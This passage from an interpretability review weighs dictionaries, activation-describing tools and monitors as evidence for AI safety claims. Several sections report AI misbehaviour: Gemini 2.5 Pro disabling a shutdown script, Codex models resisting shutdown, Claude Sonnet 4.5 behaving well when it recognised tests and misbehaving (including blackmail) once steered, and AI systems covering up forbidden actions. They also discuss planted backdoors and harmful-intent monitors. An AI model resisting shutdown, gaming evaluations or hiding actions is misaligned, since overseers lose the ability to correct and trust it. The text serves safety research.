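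A model can have legible neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, and all 36,864 of them write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If even a tenth of these neurons mean different things, their directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. When Bushnaq and colleagues split up a model's weights, they found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons, which supports this view.

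If Linsefors is right, the case against dictionaries is strongest for transcoders and for SAEs trained on MLP activations. It is much weaker for SAEs trained on the residual stream, which has no natural units to read instead.

Even for MLPs, some of what dictionaries find is really in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder latents are effectively single neurons, with the same input direction, output direction and activity. The most active neurons explained most of the MLP's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's latents. The latents that did not match a neuron varied between training runs and did not reproduce how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Yet many of them represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. Some of these latents may be artefacts of training, and others may be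 real combinations of neurons that reading neurons one at a time would miss.

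## Do tools that answer in words add meaning that is not there?

To label a neuron, somebody has to find what activates it and then describe the pattern. Three recent tools instead turn an activation directly into words. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of the activation, an activation oracle answers questions about it, and the Jacobian lens lists words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Their output is much easier to read than a list of latents. But a language model can write fluently about almost anything, so a fluent description is no evidence that the activation contains what the description says.

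### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

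‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries. To produce these, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

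After this first stage, the descriptions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60 to 80%. So about half of the final score came from imitating one model's guesses about what another was processing. Scores on five tests with known answers also rose during training, though the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one of them, a classification test, rose only from 83% to 86%.

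The reward can favour a false description over a vague one. Suppose an activation is (1, 0), where the first coordinate represents Korean history and the second a particular Korean king. The reconstructor produces (0.7, 0) from "a text about Korean history", which has a squared error of 0.09. It produces (0.9, 0.2) from a description that also names the king, which has an error of 0.05. The text never mentions the king, but naming him lowers the error because his name also suggests Korean history.

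When describing a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false, though most of the false ones were at least related to the text. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations.

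The researchers then deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction most, deleting a related false claim hurt it less, and deleting an unrelated false claim hurt it least. This fits the example of the king. However, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning, so the reward may not cause them. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true, and the researchers now look for recurring themes and put little weight on details.

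These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about a text with the text itself. But people usually use the tool to learn what the model is thinking, and they can't check claims about that in the same way. The verbalizer could also infer more than the activation contains. If an activation represents "night shift" and "hospital", the verbalizer might write that the user is a nurse. The user might well be a nurse even if the model being studied never concluded that.

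Another worry was that the two copies might develop a private code, in which the wording carried information that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence against such a code. Shortening them to a few sentences reduced it more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

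Editing the descriptions provides the best evidence that they capture something the model uses. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about grabbing a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description at the end of the first line. They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, though some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

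Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 indicated that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. The edit did not add any mention of odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something about how the model represented the reward. But the model's behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers found that the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

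### Questions that suggest their own answers

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and a question about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models to answer a wide range of questions. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the training set had about a million examples. Roughly 600,000 asked for the words before or after the token the activation came from, 300,000 asked about the instructions the model had received, and 60,000 were question-answer pairs.

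Most of this training teaches the oracle to recover nearby text. It can then answer many questions by reasoning about that text, as any language model could, so its answer may not reflect what the original model computed. Researchers call this problem text inversion. For example, if the oracle can recover the words "but that would be negative", it can guess why a model abandoned a calculation.

The question can also reveal the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave the irrelevant explanation that "C4YOURSELF" was meant to be memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than the verbalizer's, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question. They used only one narrow set of questions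 in the final training, which probably made both problems worse.

A separate evaluation, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found similar faults in the released oracles. When a logic puzzle lacked key information, the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about. It was better at explaining why a reasoning model had changed course, but an experiment with edited text suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge.

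The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They could detect subtle steering of a model before it showed in the model's text. This is good evidence that they read the activation, since they could not have inferred the steering from the text. For other questions, a useful control is to ask the oracle the same question without an activation. If its answers are just as good, they do not come from the activation.

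*Building Better Activation Oracles* changes the training data to include text that the target model generated and to avoid questions that text inversion can answer. These changes reduced invention and vagueness modestly but significantly. A post about the same project, *Building better activation oracles*, calls the gains in capability "marginal".

### Words the model tends to produce

The Jacobian lens does not use a second language model, so no describer can embellish its output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then computes

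scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the words at the top. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word at several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared at some layers and "seven" at later ones. The target words almost never appeared without these instructions, which is a useful control because a lens that added content that wasn't there would sometimes have produced them anyway.

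The swapping experiment described earlier also used the lens to identify the small component of a concept's activation. That component affected the model's answers far more than the much larger remainder did. Swapping the lens's own directions worked even better, putting the second concept among the top five answers in 88% of trials. The remainder's slight effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed. These are strong results about what the model can report, but they are less surprising because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words.

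Averaging over prompts can hide a concept whose effect depends on context. Suppose moving an activation along some direction raises the score for "danger" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not show "danger" for that direction.

The lens also ranks the vocabulary for any input, including a random vector, so some word always comes first. In roughly the first third of the model, the top words are mostly noise.

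Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. The model's prediction fitted the tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens's readout. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model had used the tense both times, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model is not using the property the word names.

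*J-Lens*, an outside test on GPT-2, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens by one measure at all 11 layers tested. At the first of these layers, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer about 11,000th. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences of text instead of the original 30 hardly changed the results. These results suggest that the lens may not work on every model, but they do not refute the findings on Claude, because GPT-2 is far smaller and older.

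### What the J++ lens filters out

Later versions are designed to make the readout cleaner. *R-lens* changes how the slopes are calculated, partly by treating some factors in the model's nonlinear functions as constants. For SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), for example, the true slope at g = −2 is −0.09, but holding σ(g) constant gives 0.12. The new readouts contain fewer irrelevant words in early layers and show some concepts that the original lens misses. However, the altered slope no longer gives the exact effect of a small change to the activation.

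Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, describe another version, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, even those with very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens slopes and filters "spurious" words out of the readout. In the team's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

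Some filtering is clearly reasonable, because a word that appears near the top for almost every input reveals nothing about any particular one. But some odd words are informative. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* reports that Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the readout on ambiguous English text, such as poems and crossword hints. Interventions showed that these phrases helped the model work out the context, even though they look like errors. A filter that removed words with no obvious connection to the text would have removed them. The J++ announcement does not give the team's rule for deciding which words are spurious, although the team has released its code.

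Researchers cannot tell whether a filter removes too much by testing it only on reasoning steps they already know. If they expect "Texas" to appear, a filter that deletes everything unexpected will still pass the test. Before discarding a word, researchers could check whether it appears only on certain kinds of text and whether ablating its direction changes the model's behaviour. The discarded clusters need a similar check, because slopes might be noisiest where the model is doing something unusual.

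### Concepts that have no word

All three tools would have trouble describing concepts that people have never named. A model could plausibly have such concepts, because training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the patterns it finds have names. A tool limited to existing words would output the nearest ones. Suppose the lens has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two familiar words, and the model has a single unnamed concept along (0.6, 0.8). The lens would list both words, and a reader would conclude that the model has two familiar concepts instead of one unnamed concept.

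Lacking a single word for a concept is a fairly mild problem. The basic lens covers only concepts that match one token, but a longer description can cover many others, such as "between 35 and 55 characters into the line". A model may also be unable to describe something that people could easily name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model. Other methods can detect such a trigger even when the model cannot describe it.

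It is hard to estimate how much of what a model represents cannot be put into words. A small set of lens directions, typically up to 25, never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in an activation, but the rest includes properties that do have names, such as the tense of a passage. The 20 to 40% that natural language autoencoders leave unexplained may likewise be due to a poor reconstructor or a description that is too short. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used the lens in reverse on a small Qwen model, building steering directions from lists of words. This worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capitals, but was unreliable for behaviours that words did not clearly capture. The unreliable results could mean that some behaviours depend on unnamed concepts, but the words may also have been poorly chosen.

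One reply is that people can learn new words. Doctors and physicists coin words when they need them, and often teach them through examples. Researchers could invent a name for a direction that existing words describe badly, show people passages where the direction is active and similar passages where it is not, and then ask them to sort new passages.

Sorting well would not be enough, because readers also found common patterns in most of the sentence sets that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose using random directions. People who had learned the word should also predict the effects of ablating or amplifying the direction better than people who had only the best description in existing words, and better than people who had learned a word for a random direction.

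This reply only helps with concepts that researchers have already isolated, and they may have isolated the wrong thing. People could easily learn a word for "starts with S, except in 'short'" and use it to predict correctly when the absorbed latent is active, but the word would refer to something the dictionary had created.

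## What do these distortions mean for claims that a model is safe?

Developers use interpretability tools when they check a model before release. They may use the results to report that the model has a dangerous property, such as a hidden goal, to explain why it misbehaved, or to conclude that it has no dangerous property of a certain kind. A tool that distorts the model can be good enough for the first two uses but give very little support for the third.

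### Why omission matters most for claims of absence

If researchers report a hidden goal, the main worry is that the goal is an artefact of the tool. But they can check a specific finding in other ways, such as by testing for the behaviour the goal would produce. It also doesn't matter much here if the tool missed half of what the model contains, because that doesn't affect whether the reported goal exists.

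An explanation of misbehaviour is more vulnerable to omission, since the real cause may be in the part the tool left out, but researchers can still test its predictions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example. Partway through a series of maths problems, the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, as that explanation predicted. They did not need tools that examine the model's internals. The explanation may not cover every model, because the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally still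 resisted shutdown.

A claim that a model lacks some property gives researchers nothing specific to check. If nothing in a tool's output looks deceptive, the model may not be deceptive, or the tool may have missed the deception.

Suppose a dictionary with ten million latents leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, which is about what Engels and colleagues' curve shows for one layer of Gemma. If the dictionary is missing a component that carries 0.1% of the variance, adding a perfect latent for it would lower the unexplained share only to 19.9%. It would therefore be almost impossible to tell from the reconstruction score that the component had been missing.

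Rare features are even easier to miss. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and that when active it adds a squared length equal to a tenth of the total variance. Its share of the variance is about

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.001%

so 20,000 such features would fit into the missing 20%. A model's response to a hidden trigger could easily be a feature like this, because the trigger would hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

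Gurnee and colleagues' swapping experiment showed that variance does not measure effect on behaviour, so a small remainder is not necessarily harmless. The remainder might, however, contain only minor details such as punctuation.

Misdivision is also a problem for safety claims, because absorption could leave gaps in a latent for deception, as it did in the latent for "starts with S".

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the tool would have found the problem if there had been one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. If it finds such goals half of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

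0.10 × 0.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%

If it finds them 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A model might also start behaving in ways that a particular monitor doesn't detect, which would lower the tool's success rate.

Researchers can estimate this success rate by training a goal into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Reconstruction scores don't measure it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran this kind of exercise, which Google DeepMind praises but considers far from perfect. The investigators had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

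Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, have done well on a harder version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using them beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. That is better evidence that the tool can find hidden problems, but a success rate for goals that researchers planted may not apply to goals that a model acquires another way.

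### Detecting harmful intent

A monitor for one known danger doesn't need a complete list of features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help with this narrower task. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every coordinate of the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier limited to a few meaningful SAE latents seemed more likely to rely on the relevant concepts.

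The researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also gave some harmful-looking prompts an innocent task, such as counting the words in the text. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

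The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a classifier fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

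Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, to see whether the SAE had lost relevant information. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on familiar kinds of prompt | Loss on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

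The loss from reconstruction was 16 to 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts, which a safety monitor most needs to handle, as on familiar ones. Anyone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything relevant.

It is less clear why the classifiers built on a few latents did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have helped. The SAE may have missed or mixed some of the relevant concepts. Or the accidental patterns may have had their own latents, so limiting the number of latents did not stop the classifiers from relying on them. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes and are now unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of building a monitor than against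 SAEs as descriptions of a model.

A linear probe's success at detecting harmful requests doesn't guarantee that linear probes will work well for other targets. Harmful requests are fairly well defined, and probes for deception have done much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. They then removed this and other accidental differences. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAEs were.

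### Known and unknown concepts

One task at one layer could have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a tweet was happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on SAE latents. They also tried conditions that might favor SAEs, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels.

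The SAE classifiers did worse on average in every condition. They did better on some individual datasets, so SAEs might still have been worth adding to a set of other methods, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that combinations with SAEs did not consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods alone.

However, Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE classifier could use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not systematically beat probes that use attention to combine information from different tokens.

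Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most of the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In detection, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something), the researcher names a concept in advance and the method has to act on it. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because it computes its latents from the activation, so the latents cannot contain more information about the concept than the activation does. For steering, SAEs also compete with prompting, which works well because developers train models to follow instructions.

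*Position* argues that SAEs are much better suited to tasks where the goal is to find the relevant concept. For example, a researcher may want to know which properties of a headline predict that people will click on it. The answer might be surprise, a familiar concept that the researcher had not thought to test. Unlike a probe, an SAE provides a long list of candidates, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks. *Position* also counts Lindsey and colleagues' work on how Claude plans poems and does addition as this kind of discovery.

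This distinction explains most, but not all, of the conflicting results. Finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset is a discovery task, yet Kantamneni and colleagues did as well with simpler methods as with SAEs. In one of these methods, they trained an ordinary probe and read the passages of general text that it scored highest. That method requires labelled data, so SAEs may still be better when researchers have no particular property in mind.

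For safety, the argument supports using SAEs to find possible problems that other methods can then confirm. It does not make an SAE's failure to find a problem any better as evidence that the model has none, because a tool can be very good at suggesting things nobody had thought of and still miss most of what is in the model.

### What safety assessments have established

Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the clearest examples of interpretability helping with a practical safety decision. According to Google DeepMind's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it did, so the tests were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

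Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in which the field has invested heavily, did not outperform this vector.

The experiment is good evidence that the original 0% misbehavior rate should not have reassured anyone, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use. The tests were artificial, the steering only partly removed the model's awareness that it was being tested, and the 8% describes a model that the researchers had altered.

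The vector may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, not just awareness of being tested. Subtracting it could then have caused bad behaviour that the unaltered model would never have shown. DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it an important alternative to rule out. The choice of vector also matters, because several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Picking the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would exaggerate the problem, so DeepMind advises choosing one by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and only then measuring misbehaviour.

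The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt, because the autoencoders' descriptions contain many false claims. This is a sensible use of an unreliable tool, since a false lead takes some time to check but a true one can reveal a problem that would not have shown in the model's written answers. A description that didn't mention testing would have been much weaker evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

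Neurons can also provide leads. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models by reading their descriptions and the passages that most strongly activated them, without training a detector on labelled examples. These neurons were usually weaker detectors than trained classifiers, but steering models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons chosen this way are probably most useful when nobody has labelled examples of the danger.

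Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately trained problems into the fine-tuned models, such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. This is easier than auditing a model without the original, which provides a baseline.

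Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and they measure success by how badly it then does on questions about the subject. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such methods had removed cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Low test scores had made the models look safer than they were. An imperfect internal tool was enough to undermine the claim that the knowledge was gone, although it could not have established that claim.

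Auditors who examine a model's neurons avoid a dictionary's reconstruction error, but they have to choose which of the many neurons to read and can overlook the one that matters.

### How the laboratories changed their aims

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. The negative results of March 2025 led the team to make SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stressed that they did not consider SAEs useless, but they no longer expected them to transform the field. In September 2025, Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reported that Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

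*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this a general policy. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now starts from a safety problem, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then looks for a task on current models that would show progress on that problem. Researchers are to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail.

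The team most regretted how it had measured progress in its SAE work. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it further would make possible. It learned more from practical tasks. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things, but prefers a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

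DeepMind's view of neural networks also helps explain the change. The team thinks networks have some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. Interpretability researchers have made progress on the readable structure but very little on the tail. The team is willing to use strategies that ignore the tail or limit its effects. Ignoring it is reasonable when the goal is to find or explain a particular problem. But anyone claiming that a model has no dangerous behaviour would have to show that the tail cannot produce any.

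Anthropic moved in a similar direction a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team has since shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

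One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

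These reasons create demand for both explanations after incidents and monitors that run all the time. Researchers can test an explanation. With a monitor, a lack of alerts has to be evidence that the model isn't misbehaving, and developers will depend on that evidence more if written reasoning becomes less useful. The new priorities could produce much better monitors for known kinds of misbehaviour, but they are less likely to show that a model has no unknown kind.

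Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of interpretability. That risk seems greatest if developers treat success at finding particular problems as evidence that few others remain.

### The case for continuing full reverse-engineering

The need to show that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a strong reason to continue the more ambitious project of explaining all of its mechanisms. A complete explanation would leave no unexplained part that could contain a dangerous mechanism. Even a partial explanation could help if researchers could put a firm limit on what the unexplained part can do. A list of successful practical applications would not provide that limit.

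Critics also worry about which research the pragmatic approach favors. In a comment on DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. A preference for research that pays off within ten years might have ruled both out. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability methods require more resources than simple alternatives but have to beat them on the same tasks. This competition may favor work that improves scores, even if it explains little.

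The ambitious project may also be more feasible than it looked in 2025. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible, part of DeepMind's pessimism came from the limits of dictionaries rather than from the networks, and AI agents could run the necessary experiments on a large scale. But explaining how legible neurons produce behaviour together would still take a great deal of work.

DeepMind accepts parts of this case. It calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. It also agrees that some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven research, though team members disagree about how much. But it claims that one more researcher would usually do more good on practical safety problems. One person who replied to Ngo argued similarly that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially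 reduce the risks from AI.

Staffing estimates from 2025 give that argument some support. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These estimates predate Anthropic's change of priorities, so reverse engineering may since have lost some of its lead.

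DeepMind would judge both approaches by what they achieve on practical tasks. This is a fair test of whether an ambitious method has found anything real, provided some of the tasks depend on completeness. For example, one team could train hidden behaviours into a model without revealing how many, and another could try to find them all and estimate how many it had missed. A slower method that accounts for more of the model might do better at this than one that quickly finds a single hidden goal.
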